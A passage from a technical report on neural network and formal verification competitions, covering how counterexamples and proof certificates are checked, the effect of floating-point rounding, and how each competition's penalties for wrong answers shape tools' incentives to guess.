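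Organisers could settle many of these cases by rerunning the network with more digits. For a ReLU network the calculation can even be exact, because it uses only additions, multiplications and maxima of numbers that a computer can store exactly. This would be slow for a large network, but only borderline points would need it. Organisers could then give B no points in the first example and penalise A in the second. However, the network that an engineer installs also rounds its results, so the engineer may care about a violation that occurs only in 32-bit arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that their reference output is itself rounded and may differ from the exact arithmetic that many verifiers assume.

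Some practical problems remain for anyone who copies the rule:

- **The size of the outputs.** A tolerance of 0.0001 is large for a network whose outputs range from 0 to 0.001. For outputs near 1,000 it is tiny, because neighbouring 32-bit numbers are already about 0.00006 apart. Proposers can help by scaling their outputs and avoiding thresholds that lie very close to the true maximum.
- **Jumps in the network.** The networks in the traffic sign benchmark contain sign units, which return −1 or +1. If rounding moves the input of such a unit from just below 0 to just above it, the network's output can change by far more than 0.0001. A tolerance on the output does not cover such cases.
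- **Bounds that 32-bit numbers can't represent.** The 32-bit number closest to 0.1 is about 0.1000000015. If the specification requires an input of at most 0.1 and a tool writes this number with all its digits, the point could fail an exact check. Tools should therefore round their inputs towards the inside of the box.
- **Different processors.** Teams choose different machine types, so the reference run for two identical counterexamples may take place on different CPUs. The fixed software versions remove most of the variation, but perhaps not all of it.

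### Agate's 955 penalties

Ladner and colleagues publish a table of "Incorrect Results (or Missing CE)", where CE stands for counterexample. It counts both proofs that another tool's counterexample refuted and claimed violations whose own counterexample was missing or invalid. Agate has the most entries, with 955, followed by NeuralSAT with 94. Agate's entries seem to come mostly, and perhaps entirely, from invalid counterexamples rather than false proofs.

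David Shriver, Agate's developer, blames its penalties on a late bug in the code that writes its counterexamples, and the results fit this explanation. Agate runs a simple adversarial attack alongside its proof method, and such attacks find many violations in these benchmarks. Yet all 254 answers for which Agate received points were proofs, so the violations that its attack found must be among its 955 penalties, 661 of which are on safeNLP.

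On three benchmarks, there are too many penalties for false proofs to explain them all. A false proof is penalised only if some tool has a valid counterexample for that instance, so one tool can't have more penalised proofs on a benchmark than the benchmark has known violations.

| Benchmark | Instances | Proven by α,β-CROWN | Instances that could be violated | Agate's penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
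| cGAN | 21 | 8 | at most 13 | 18 |
| ml4acopf | 69 | 62 | at most 7 | 15 |
| nn4sys | 194 | 194 | 0 | 1 |

If α,β-CROWN's proofs are right, at least 14 of these 34 penalties were for claimed violations of properties that hold, so Agate got the verdict wrong as well as the counterexample. Ladner and colleagues do not explain these answers. The bug in the output code may therefore not be Agate's only problem, but false alarms differ from unsound proofs because they would not lead anyone to wrongly trust a network.

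The totals do not always show whether a tool reported a bad counterexample or claimed a false proof. NeuralSAT received 86 of its 94 penalties on safeNLP, where the organisers credited it with 573 violations. These add up to 659, close to the 662 known violations, so the 86 penalised answers were probably all on instances with a real violation. NeuralSAT could have made either error on those instances. An engineer who wants to rely on its proofs needs to know which one it made.

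The organisers publish each tool's result files, so readers can look up the verdicts behind the penalties. This would be easier if the report had separate columns for refuted proofs and for missing or invalid counterexamples. The other competitions treat some of these cases differently. Dolmen returns UNKNOWN for an incomplete model, and the scoring section of the SMT-COMP rules does not penalise the solver for this. In SV-COMP, a tool that reports a true violation with an unconfirmed witness neither gains nor loses points.

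Developers can avoid most of these penalties by having the tool check each counterexample before printing it. The tool can read the file back, run the input through the same version of ONNX Runtime on the CPU and compare the result with the specification. If the check fails, the tool can continue searching or answer unknown. The check takes one run of the network and would have caught Agate's bug on the first violation. Shriver has since fixed the bug and extended Agate's tests to detect such errors.

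## Checking proofs that a property holds

An unsat verdict cannot be checked by evaluating a single point, so checking it requires a proof certificate. SAT solvers now routinely produce these certificates. Some research verifiers produce them for neural networks, but VNN-COMP does not require them.

### How the SAT Competition came to require proofs

In the SAT Competition (2011), Allen Van Gelder ran an experimental track, without prizes, for solvers that wrote evidence for their unsat verdicts. Two years later the organisers made proofs compulsory in the tracks for unsatisfiable formulas. The SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT* (2013) page compares the formats they accepted. A resolution proof records which earlier clauses the solver combined to get each new one. A checker can follow it quickly, but the proof may not fit into the 100 GB of disk space, and few solvers are easy to extend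 to produce one. A clausal proof lists only the new clauses, in order, so the checker has to work out why each one follows. Adding clausal proof output to a solver typically takes about ten lines of code.

Every entrant chose a clausal format, which took them the least effort and left the most work to the checker. The following year the organisers accepted only DRAT, a more general clausal format, as the SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT* (2014) page explains. The entrants' choice thus decided the type of format.

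Requiring proofs can expose solver bugs that comparing answers misses. *SAT Competition 2018* (Heule, Järvisalo and Suda, 2019) describes BreakIDGlucose, which won a 2013 track for hard combinatorial formulas, both satisfiable and unsatisfiable. The solver misread some input files and immediately answered unsat on eight hard formulas. None of its answers was wrong, so comparing it with other solvers could not expose the bug. After its developers fixed the bug, it could no longer solve those eight formulas. If the track had required proofs, the solver could not have submitted valid ones for them. Proofs have been compulsory in the Main track since 2014.

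### A clausal proof for four clauses

The first section of this report used a formula with four clauses that no assignment satisfies:

1. a or b
2. not a or b
3. a or not b
4. not a or not b

SAT solvers write variables as numbers, with a minus sign for "not" and a 0 at the end of each clause. With 1 for a and 2 for b, a DRAT proof for this formula has two lines:

```
1 0
0
```

The first line adds the clause "a". The second adds the empty clause, which no assignment can satisfy, so deriving it proves that the formula is unsatisfiable.

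The checker must confirm that each added clause is justified. For the clause "a", it assumes that a is false. Clause 1 then forces b to be true, which makes clause 3 false. The assumption is therefore impossible, so the checker accepts the clause. The empty clause needs no assumption. The accepted clause "a" makes a true, clause 2 then forces b to be true, and this makes clause 4 false.

This procedure is called unit propagation, and finding the right clauses is the expensive part. Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues (2016), in *Efficient Certified RAT Verification*, note that a checker may have to propagate thousands of clauses to confirm a single line. They introduced the LRAT format, which adds hints naming the clauses to use:

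```
5  1 0  1 3 0
6  0    5 2 4 0
```

The first line contains the new clause's number, 5, then the clause itself, then the hints, which are clauses 1 and 3 in that order. The second line adds the empty clause as number 6, with clauses 5, 2 and 4 as hints. The checker follows the hints in order without searching. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues extended an existing DRAT checker, DRAT-trim, to write the hints, so solvers did not have to produce them.

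Real proofs also contain lines that delete clauses. Deleting a clause can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable, so the checker deletes it without checking the step and then has fewer clauses to search.

DRAT and LRAT also allow steps that add clauses that do not follow from the formula. For example, if a formula's only clause is "a or b", the clause "a" does not follow from it, because a false and b true is a solution. But no clause contains "not a", so setting a to true cannot make any clause false, and adding "a" leaves the formula satisfiable. The general rule (RAT, for resolution asymmetric tautology) also covers cases where "not a" does occur, if the checker can confirm a condition for each clause containing it. Solvers need these steps because some of their techniques rewrite the formula in ways that preserve satisfiability but lose solutions.

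### Time limits and verified checkers

A checker can be wrong, so the competition uses two. In 2018, DRAT-trim read the solver's proof, removed unnecessary parts and wrote an LRAT proof, which ACL2check then confirmed. ACL2check's developers had proven it correct in a theorem prover, which was feasible because an LRAT checker is so simple. The result does not depend on DRAT-trim being correct. If DRAT-trim accepts a faulty proof, it either fails to produce a valid LRAT proof or produces one anyway, in which case the formula really is unsat.

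*SAT Competition 2020* (Froleyks, Heule and colleagues, 2021) reports that the verified checker sometimes ran out of resources, and that the organisers then accepted DRAT-trim's result. Froleyks and colleagues found no case in which the verified checker rejected a proof that DRAT-trim had accepted. But *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) reports soundness defects in three proof checkers, including DRAT-trim, so the fallback was weaker than it may have looked.

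Even a verified checker can give wrong results, because its correctness proof may not cover the whole program. Philipp had AI agents write a verified LRAT checker and then deliberately introduced errors into it. One altered version, with two exit commands swapped, still passed verification but printed "verified" for every proof it rejected. Developers can catch this error by testing the checker on a few proofs they know are invalid.

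Checking needs generous time limits. The organisers allowed 20,000 seconds per proof in 2018 and 45,000 in 2020. In *The Results of SAT Competition 2025*, Codel, Fazekas and colleagues (2025) report limits of 5,000 seconds for the solver and 45,000 for the chain of checkers. If the checkers run out of time, the instance counts as unsolved. They observe that checking now takes about as long as solving and that the LRAT step is much faster. They also ask whether to add a track that counts both times together. Only solving time counts at present, so a solver can save time by writing a terse proof that is slow to check. The new track would remove that advantage.

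Memory was also a problem. After the sequential track moved to the cluster in Munich in 2025, where each run had 30 GB, some runs crashed while checking large proofs.

Since 2023 entrants have been able to choose their checker. The SAT Competition lists three choices for 2026:

| Choice | First program | Verified checker | What the proof can express |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | dpr-trim | cake_lpr | Everything in DRAT, plus a more general kind of redundant clause |
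| GRAT | gratgen | GRAT's own | DRAT proofs, to which the first program adds hints |
| VeriPB | veripb | CakePB | Linear inequalities over 0/1 variables |

A more expressive proof format helps solvers that use reasoning, such as counting arguments, that is awkward to write as clauses. Solvers whose techniques no format supports can enter an Experimental Track, but they receive an award only if they outperform one of the top three Main-track solvers.

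Checking proofs finds solver errors. Of the 64 solvers and configurations submitted in 2020, the organisers moved four out of the Main track for invalid proofs, although some of the four had given the right verdict. They disqualified six for reporting solutions that did not satisfy the formula.

The 2026 parallel track still does not require proofs, only solutions for satisfiable formulas. Froleyks and colleagues wrote in 2021 that nobody knew a good way to log proofs efficiently in parallel solvers. SAtRes entered a variant of its parallel solver that checked proofs while it ran. The variant performed much worse overall, but it also used a different underlying solver, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from checking.

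### SMT-COMP's Proof Exhibition Track

An SMT proof needs clausal steps and also steps about numbers, functions or arrays. The first section's formula x > 2, y > 2, x + y < 6 is unsat over the integers, and a short proof has two stages:

1. Since x and y are integers, x ≥ 3, y ≥ 3 and x + y ≤ 5.
2. Adding x ≥ 3 and y ≥ 3 gives x + y ≥ 6, which contradicts x + y ≤ 5.

The second stage is a Farkas certificate, which consists of one multiplier for each inequality, here 1 for all three. Multiplying each inequality by its multiplier and adding the results gives a false statement, here 6 ≤ 5. A solver may need a long search to find the multipliers, but a checker can confirm them with only multiplication and addition.

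Other theories need their own rules. A solver also rewrites the formula extensively before it starts solving, and the proof has to justify that rewriting too. Philipp found an SMT solver whose proofs were valid but refuted something other than the solver's input.

SMT-COMP added an experimental Proof Exhibition Track in 2022. *18th International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2023)* (Bobot, Bromberger and Hoenicke, 2023) describes the track's second year. Solvers received only unsatisfiable instances and printed a proof. Each team used its own proof format and could describe it in up to two extra pages. The organisers wanted to compare formats, checkers and solvers qualitatively, so they named no winners.

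The first edition of SMT-COMP's proof track produced 800 GB of output, mostly from a few combinations of solver and instance, and strained the servers. For 2023 the organisers reduced the number of instances and had a script delete very large proofs. They did not think a ranked track was possible yet, because the solvers were still far from a common proof format. SMT-COMP dropped the track in 2024, when it moved to machines with less memory, and none of its five tracks in 2026 is about proofs.

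Two differences from SAT probably explain the outcome. SAT solvers already used clauses internally, so they could adopt a proof format with a few lines of code, but SMT solvers have no such shared representation. The SAT organisers also supplied the checkers, whereas SMT-COMP left formats and checkers to the teams.

Philipp's work suggests that certified SMT answers are becoming practical in narrow settings. An extended version of the solver Z3 produced certificates for 3,726 queries from checking 20 packages of Rust code, and verified checkers accepted every certificate. The work covered only one solver and one source of queries.

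### Invariants as evidence in SV-COMP

SV-COMP accepts a weaker kind of proof for programs, the correctness witness. It carries invariants, which are statements that hold every time the program reaches a certain point. Consider this loop:

```
int i = 0, s = 0;
while (i < 1000) { i = i + 1; s = s + 2; }
assert(s == 2000);
```

A verifier could report that "s = 2i and i ≤ 1000" holds whenever the program tests the loop condition. A validator then checks three things:

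- The invariant holds at the start, because s and i are both 0.
- One pass through the loop preserves it. If s = 2i and i < 1000, then after the pass s + 2 = 2(i + 1) and i + 1 ≤ 1000.
- When the loop ends, i is at least 1000, and the invariant limits it to 1000. So i = 1000 and s = 2000.

The validator doesn't have to go through the 1,000 passes or trust the verifier, because a false invariant fails one of the first two checks. An invariant can also be true but too weak to prove the property. With "s = 2i" alone, the third check fails, because the invariant allows i = 1001 and s = 2002. The validator then has to find the missing part itself.

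SV-COMP gives validators more than three times as long for proofs as for violations, because proofs are harder to check. A validator has to prove statements about all values of the variables, typically with an SMT solver, so it is a large program that may have bugs. A confirmed witness is therefore weaker evidence than an LRAT proof that a verified checker has accepted. But verifiers with very different methods can all write invariants, since an invariant is a formula about the program's variables.

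### A certificate for a neural network

A network has no loops, but its ReLU units create many cases. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac et al., 2022) introduced certificates for verifiers that split on these cases and solve a linear problem in each. Each certificate is a tree that follows the verifier's splits, with a Farkas certificate at each leaf.

The small network from the first section is enough to build one. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1. Let b₁ and b₂ be the values that enter the two ReLU units, and h₁ and h₂ the values that leave them. Three equations describe everything except the ReLU units:

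(1) x₁ − x₂ − b₁ = 0
(2) x₂ − x₁ − b₂ = 0
(3) h₁ + h₂ − y = 0

The property is y < 1.5, so the verifier looks for a point with y ≥ 1.5. It splits on the first unit, which has input b₁ and output h₁. If b₁ ≥ 0, the unit passes its input on, which adds the equation b₁ − h₁ = 0. If b₁ ≤ 0, h₁ is 0.

Adding equations (1) and (2) gives b₁ + b₂ = 0. So the split on the first unit also decides the second, and the verifier records this as a lemma in each branch. *PICID* (2025) calls the bound on b₂ the causing bound and the resulting bound on h₂ the derived bound. The multipliers prove the causing bound, and a fixed rule about ReLU units then gives the derived bound.

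| | Branch b₁ ≥ 0 | Branch b₁ ≤ 0 |
|---|---|---|
| First unit | h₁ = b₁ | h₁ = 0 |
| Lemma about the second unit | b₂ ≤ 0, so h₂ = 0 | b₂ ≥ 0, so h₂ = b₂ |
| Equations to add, each with multiplier 1 | (1), (3) and b₁ − h₁ = 0 | (2), (3) and b₂ − h₂ = 0 |
| Sum | x₁ − x₂ + h₂ − y = 0 | x₂ − x₁ + h₁ − y = 0 |
| Largest possible left-hand side | 1 − 0 + 0 − 1.5 = −0.5 | 1 − 0 + 0 − 1.5 = −0.5 |

In both branches, the left-hand side must equal 0 but cannot exceed −0.5, so neither contains a counterexample. Since every point belongs to at least one branch, the property holds.

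In general, the leaf of such a tree is a set of equations A·V = 0 with a lower and an upper bound for every variable in V. The certificate is a vector w with one multiplier per equation. The checker multiplies, adds, and computes the largest value that the sum can take within the bounds. If that value is negative, the leaf is empty. (A sum whose smallest value is positive works equally well.)

The checker traverses the tree, confirms that each split covers all cases, checks the lemmas and evaluates the sum at each leaf. Isac and colleagues note that this requires no division, which makes the calculation more stable.

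The verifier collects the multipliers as it works. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes a method that keeps two vectors for each variable, one proving its current upper bound and one proving its current lower bound, and updates them whenever it tightens a bound. When a variable's lower bound exceeds its upper bound, the verifier combines the two vectors into the certificate for that leaf.

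### Proof size and later designs

The number of leaves can double with every split, so a certificate can become very large. Because verification is NP-complete, most computer scientists expect that some properties have no short proof in any format.

The ACAS Xu networks have 300 ReLU units, so each leaf needs at least 300 multipliers. At 8 bytes per multiplier, a tree with a million leaves takes roughly 2.4 GB, not counting lemmas.

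Isac and colleagues added proof production to the verifier Marabou and tested it on these collision-avoidance networks. Proof production succeeded in almost all cases and added little overhead. The networks are small by the standards of VNN-COMP, which includes VGGNet16, a network that classifies large images, so this result does not show that the method would be practical on most of the competition's benchmarks.

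*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) shrinks proofs by deleting lemmas that the final contradictions don't depend on. Its best algorithm made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but added 7% to 20% to the verifier's run time. *PICID* uses the proofs to speed up the search. If the contradiction at a leaf depends on only three of the twenty splits above it, the verifier can record that these three cannot occur together and skip every other branch that contains them. SAT solvers have long learned clauses from failed branches in a similar way.

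*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher et al., 2025) covers verifiers that replace a large network with a smaller one that approximates it. The certificate has two parts, a proof for the smaller network and a proof that its result carries over to the original. Elboher and colleagues describe this work as preliminary.

A certificate can also leave out the multipliers and record only the splits. The checker then solves the linear problem at each leaf again. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2025) do this in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, where they record the splits as a tree of unit phases and evaluate their checker on 400 problems with 16 networks. These proofs are much smaller, and verifiers with different bounding methods can produce them, since most verifiers split on ReLU phases. However, the checker is more complicated because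 it has to solve optimisation problems and not just add up equations.

### Certificates for bounds computed on a graphics card

The Farkas certificates above come from verifiers that call a linear programming solver. The leading tools in VNN-COMP mostly use bound propagation on a graphics card. This method replaces each ReLU unit with straight lines above and below it.

On the small network, this method needs no split at all. The inputs b₁ and b₂ lie between −1 and 1. On that range, a ReLU unit never rises above the line through its two end points, so

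h₁ ≤ (b₁ + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (b₂ + 1)/2.

Adding these gives y ≤ (b₁ + b₂)/2 + 1. Since b₁ + b₂ = 0, y is at most 1.

The lines' slopes serve as the Farkas multipliers here. If a tool saved the slopes, the splits and the bounds for each layer, a checker could repeat the argument. It would only have to confirm that each line lies on the correct side of the unit's graph, by testing the end points and, for a lower line, zero, and then add up the terms. Poor slopes chosen by a graphics card could weaken the bound but not make it false.

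These tools process thousands of subproblems at once and normally discard the slopes afterwards. For a large network, the slopes saved for each leaf could take more space than the network itself. A tool could save only the splits and have the checker choose the slopes again, but checking would then take longer.

### Rounding errors in proofs

The property is a statement about real numbers, but verifiers compute with 32-bit or 64-bit floating-point numbers. Rounding errors can therefore lead to a false proof even if the verifier has no ordinary bug.

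Suppose a network has one input x between 0 and 1, a hidden unit h = max(0, x + 100,000,000) and the output y = h − 100,000,000. In exact arithmetic, y equals x. A verifier that uses 32-bit floating-point numbers rounds 100,000,001 to 100,000,000, because neighbouring numbers of that size are 8 apart. It therefore computes an upper bound of 0 for y and "proves" that y stays below 0.5, although x = 1 gives y = 1.

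Numbers this large are rare in trained networks, but the problem also affects such networks. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2021) tested a complete verifier, which is meant to decide every instance correctly, on image classifiers that others had trained. They found images that the verifier had declared robust but that were classified differently after small changes. They also constructed networks that misled a verifier based on bound propagation.

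A verifier can keep its bounds correct by rounding every upper bound up and every lower bound down. In the example, it would round 100,000,001 up to 100,000,008 and report an upper bound of 8. This bound is correct but too loose to prove y < 0.5, so the verifier would answer "unknown". Rounding this way throughout a verifier slows it down, and the fast numerical libraries for graphics cards generally don't let programmers choose the rounding direction.

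Certificates are another solution, because the verifier may round freely as long as the checker is exact. Suppose a verifier's solver returns 1.001 instead of 1 as the multiplier for equation (1) in the left branch of the tree. The sum becomes 1.001x₁ − 1.001x₂ − 0.001b₁ + h₂ − y, and its largest value is 1.001 − 1.5 = −0.499. This is still negative, so the inexact multipliers prove that the leaf is empty.

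The same error matters if the property is tight. For y < 1.0005, the exact multipliers give −0.0005, which proves the property, but the faulty ones give +0.0005, which does not. The checker rejects the leaf, so the user learns that this part of the proof is unreliable. Isac and colleagues suggest solving such a leaf with a slower SMT solver that produces proofs, and inserting its proof into the tree.

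This protection works only if the checker avoids rounding errors. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* therefore moved the checker into Imandra, a theorem prover that calculates with unlimited precision. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) proved that the checker is sound, meaning that if the checker accepts a tree, the original verification problem has no solution. To do this, the paper restated Farkas' lemma in a form that suits Imandra and provided a procedure that converts existing proofs into that form.

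An exact proof still applies to the network as a mathematical function, whereas the deployed network computes with rounding. The property would also hold for the deployed network if the margin between the proven bound and the threshold were larger than the rounding error.

### Waiting or starting an optional track

VNN-COMP's 2026 report by Ladner and colleagues leaves proofs as a longer-term goal, and there are good reasons not to make them compulsory soon. The entrants have no common proof format, and their methods differ more than those of SAT solvers. For example, α,β-CROWN uses bound propagation but also passes smaller networks to a mixed integer programming solver, and its developers would have to log that solver's search too. Marabou, the verifier with the longest record of producing proofs, did not enter in 2026. Requiring proofs might therefore have excluded most or all of the leading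 tools.

Cost is another reason. The SAT Competition allows nine times as long for checking as for solving. At the same ratio, VNN-COMP's cap of 6 hours per benchmark would allow up to 54 hours of checking for each tool, adding to the cost of machines that the organisers already find expensive. The checking could run on cheaper processors, but someone would still have to store the proofs.

SMT-COMP's Proof Exhibition Track is a warning as well, since it opened before the solvers agreed on a format and closed within two years.

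The argument for starting now is that the proof formats may not converge by themselves. The SAT competition introduced an experimental proof track in 2011 and required proofs in the Main track three years later, after which many more developers made their solvers produce them. Hardware model checking, which proves properties of circuit designs, has also made certificates compulsory. *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025* (2025) reports that requiring them in 2024 did not make the tools less efficient. For a newly reintroduced track, the organisers required certificates for only one of the two verdicts and left them optional for the other for the time being.

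VNN-COMP would also gain more from certificates than its caution about them suggests. Without them, readers have to trust that α,β-CROWN's 1,982 proofs and ACT's 200 on the ViT benchmark are correct. SoundnessBench and SAT ReLU only partly make up for the lack of certificates.

An optional track could avoid SMT-COMP's problems by starting small. ACAS Xu would be a good first benchmark because its networks are small, three tools solve all 186 instances, and tools have produced proofs for networks of this kind. The organisers could supply one exact checker that reads the ONNX network and the VNN-LIB file directly, so that a proof of a different problem would be rejected. They could accept two kinds of certificate, one containing multipliers and one containing only the splits, and set a size limit for both.

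The track would not need to rank tools at first. It could just publish how many of each tool's claimed proofs the checker confirmed and how long the checking took. SobolBox claimed 115 proofs on ACAS Xu in 2026 from sampling alone, so it would have no proofs to submit.

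## Penalising wrong answers

A verifier that answers unknown gets no points, so its developers have a reason to let it guess. The penalty for a wrong answer determines how likely a guess must be to be correct before it is worth the risk, and how many points a verifier loses when a bug makes it answer wrongly. The four competitions set very different penalties.

### The four rules

The SAT Competition has the harshest penalties. In 2020 its organisers disqualified solvers that reported false solutions and removed those with invalid proofs from the Main track. Correct answers could not offset either mistake.

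SMT-COMP keeps solvers that give wrong answers in the ranking but puts them at the bottom. Winterer and colleagues compare solvers by errors first and solved instances second, so a solver with 4,000 correct answers and one error ranks below a solver with ten correct answers and no errors.

SMT-COMP has counted fewer mistakes as errors since 2021. Before that, a solver that printed a slightly malformed model received an error, which in practice ruled it out. *16th International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2021)* (Barbosa, Hoenicke and Hyvarinen, 2021) argues that errors should be reserved for problems users cannot easily detect. An instance with malformed output now counts as unsolved. The 2026 rules contradict themselves on incomplete models, but the same reasoning suggests that they are intended to leave these unpenalised too.

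The 2021 rules also changed which ranking an error affects. SMT-COMP ranks solvers separately on satisfiable and unsatisfiable instances. An unsat answer on a satisfiable formula used to count as an error in the sat ranking, because the formula was satisfiable. It now counts in the unsat ranking, because it casts doubt on the solver's other unsat answers but not on its sat answers.

Beyer and Strejček report that SV-COMP has used the same point values since 2021. A correct "true" earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 32. A correct "false" earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 16. The penalty for a wrong proof is twice that for a false alarm. This fits the harm each can do, since a wrong proof may lead someone to release a faulty program, while a false alarm wastes a developer's time.

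VNN-COMP gives 10 points for a correct answer of either kind and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. In 2022 the penalty was 100 points, and the fastest tool on an instance received 2 extra points and the second fastest 1 (Müller et al.). *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak et al., 2023) records the increase to 150 and the end of the time bonus, but its rules do not give a reason for the increase. A wrong answer now cancels 15 correct ones instead of 10, which is close to SV-COMP's 16.

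### When a guess pays

Suppose a tool guesses a verdict and is right with probability p. In VNN-COMP, the guess earns 10p − 150(1 − p) points on average, which is positive if p is above 150/160, or 93.75%. For a "true" verdict in SV-COMP, the average is 2p − 32(1 − p), which is positive if p is above 32/34, or 94.1%. The threshold for "false" is the same, because SV-COMP halves both the reward and the penalty.

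| Rule | Correct answer | Wrong answer | A guess pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT Competition, Main track | One more instance solved | Removal from the track | No fixed threshold |
| SMT-COMP, division ranking | One more instance solved | Rank below every solver without errors | No fixed threshold |
| SV-COMP, "true" | +2 | −32 | 94.1% |
| SV-COMP, "false" | +1 | −16 | 94.1% |
| VNN-COMP 2022 | +10, and up to +2 for speed | −100 | 90.9%, or 89.3% with the full bonus |
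| VNN-COMP 2026 | +10 | −150 | 93.75% |

SV-COMP and VNN-COMP have almost equally strict penalties, but SV-COMP also requires a witness in many categories. In those categories, a verdict with a missing or malformed witness counts as unsolved. If the witness is well-formed, a wrong "true" loses 32 points, and a correct one earns points only if a validator confirms the witness. A guess therefore never gains points without a witness that a validator can confirm.

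In some SV-COMP categories, which do not yet require witnesses for "true" verdicts, a tool can exploit an uneven mix of correct and faulty programs. The category for overflows in concurrent programs has 660 correct programs and 8 faulty ones. A program that always answered "true" would earn 660 × 2 − 8 × 32 = 1,064 points. According to the results of SV-COMP (2026), only two verifiers scored more, iekke with 1,158 and Deagle with 1,150. The organisers check which tools qualify and would probably reject such a program, but they would find it harder to spot a real verifier that answers "true" whenever its search for bugs finds nothing.

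In VNN-COMP, guessing is useful only for unsat, since a sat answer needs a counterexample that the tool can check itself. If another tool refutes a false unsat with probability d, the false unsat earns 10(1 − d) − 150d points on average. This is positive when d is below 1/16, so a tool can gain points on average even if all its guesses are wrong. This is a concern on the ViT benchmark, whose proposers removed nearly all instances with known counterexamples.

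This calculation does not apply under a disqualification rule, because no number of correct answers makes up for a wrong one. Suppose a tool has 100 open instances and a 99% chance of guessing each one correctly. In VNN-COMP, guessing on all of them would earn an average of 990 − 150 = 840 points. Under a disqualification rule, the tool would stay in the competition only if all 100 guesses were right, which has a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. A team with a good chance of winning would not take this risk, but the rule is a weaker deterrent for a team with no chance of a prize, which has little to lose. In the Main track of the SAT Competition, guessing unsat is pointless anyway, because unsat answers need a proof.

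SMT-COMP's overall ranking across all divisions again uses points. In each division, a solver receives (n/N)² if it solves n of the N instances without errors, and −2 if it makes any error. The organisers multiply this score by log₁₀ N so that large divisions count somewhat more. Winterer and colleagues calculate that entering a possibly buggy solver is worthwhile if the probability of a soundness bug is below about 33%.

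The 33% limit applies to a solver that would otherwise solve every instance. For a solver that would score s = (n/N)² without errors, entering is worthwhile when the probability of a bug is below s/(s + 2). In 2025, cvc5 won the Equality division by solving 1,714 of 4,426 instances, which gives s = 0.15 and a limit of 7%. Solvers therefore need to be much more reliable in hard divisions, where even the best leave most instances unsolved.

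### VNN-COMP's floor at zero

Ladner and colleagues do not mention a minimum score in their scoring rules, but their result tables show every negative benchmark total as 0. A tool can therefore lose at most the points it earned on a benchmark.

A penalty lowers a verifier's score more on a small benchmark than on a large one. On ACAS Xu, nnenum received one penalty and still had 1,680 points, for a score of 90.3 out of 100. It also received one penalty on cersyve, a benchmark of 12 instances about control systems, where its three correct answers earned 30 points. Its total there was −120, which the floor raised to a score of 0. Without the floor, the score would have been −100 if the best tool solved all 12 instances.

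The following table shows what one penalty costs after rescaling, assuming that the best tool solves every instance.

| Benchmark | Instances | Score lost through one penalty | Wrong answers that reduce the score to 0, if all others are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | 1,080 | 1.4 | 68 |
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 8.1 | 12 |
| SoundnessBench | 60 | 25 | 4 |
| cersyve | 12 | 125, limited by the floor | 1 |

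A tool can thus lose 1.4 points on one benchmark and its whole score on another because of the same bug, since every benchmark has equal weight but the penalty per instance is fixed.

The floor also makes guessing more attractive on small benchmarks. A tool with k correct answers has 10k points, and if k is at most 15, one penalty takes its total to 0 or below. It therefore risks 10k points to gain 10, and guessing raises its expected score if p is above k/(k + 1). This threshold is the usual 93.75% with 15 correct answers, but 75% with three. A wrong guess doesn't lower the score of a tool that has no correct answers or whose total is already below 0. On ACAS Xu, Agate had −6,050 points and scored 0, as it would have with −50.

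SV-COMP has no such floor. In 2026, the verifier Nacpa got −40,158 points in a category of 6,789 programs that are all correct. All its wrong answers there were false alarms, and it must have given at least 2,510 of them to reach that total. SV-COMP normalises the score of each category and combines the categories into groups. Nacpa scored 5,959 in the group on unreachable code. If it had answered "unknown" on every program in that one category, it would have scored about 12,030, close to the 12,866 points that the winner, CPAchecker, scored.

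A floor would have let Nacpa keep those 12,030 points despite thousands of false alarms, but without one, a single faulty component can outweigh good results on thousands of other programs. A floor makes more sense for a competition with many small, very different benchmarks, where a tool may fail on one type of network and be reliable on the rest. Setting it at, say, −100 points per benchmark would keep some deterrent on small benchmarks while limiting how much a tool can lose on any one of them.

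### The penalties in 2026

The organisers imposed 1,135 penalties in the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026, most of them on Agate.

| Tool | Correct answers | Penalties | Share of its answers that led to a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 254 | 955 | 79% |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 | 3.4% |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 | 4.0% |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 | 0.9% |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 | 0.6% |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 | 0.4% |
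| CORA | 1,776 | 1 | 0.06% |
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 | 0.03% |

Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, n2v and Bright received no penalties. If one in 16 of a tool's answers (6.25%) is penalised, the penalties cancel all the points it earned. Only Agate exceeded this share, so every other tool gained more points from answering than it lost over the whole track. That includes SobolBox, whose unsat answers are not proofs.

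NeuralSAT received penalties only on safeNLP and SoundnessBench. It received 86 on safeNLP, so it could have had at most 994 correct answers there. Its total on that benchmark was therefore at most 9,940 − 12,900 = −2,960 points, and its score was 0, as on SoundnessBench.

Without these two zeros, NeuralSAT might have finished third. If it had answered unknown on the 86 safeNLP instances, its 573 confirmed violations alone would have scored 53, and its proofs could have raised this to at most 92. It finished 88 points behind PyRAT, so with some points from SoundnessBench it might have overtaken PyRAT. Without the floor, NeuralSAT would have lost roughly 150 to 330 more points and still finished fourth, ahead of NNV.

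The cause of NeuralSAT's errors is less clear. The eight on SoundnessBench may well be false proofs, because an earlier version of that benchmark exposed a bug in the tool. The 86 on safeNLP could be false proofs or bad counterexamples, and NeuralSAT's developers do not comment on them in their description of the tool.

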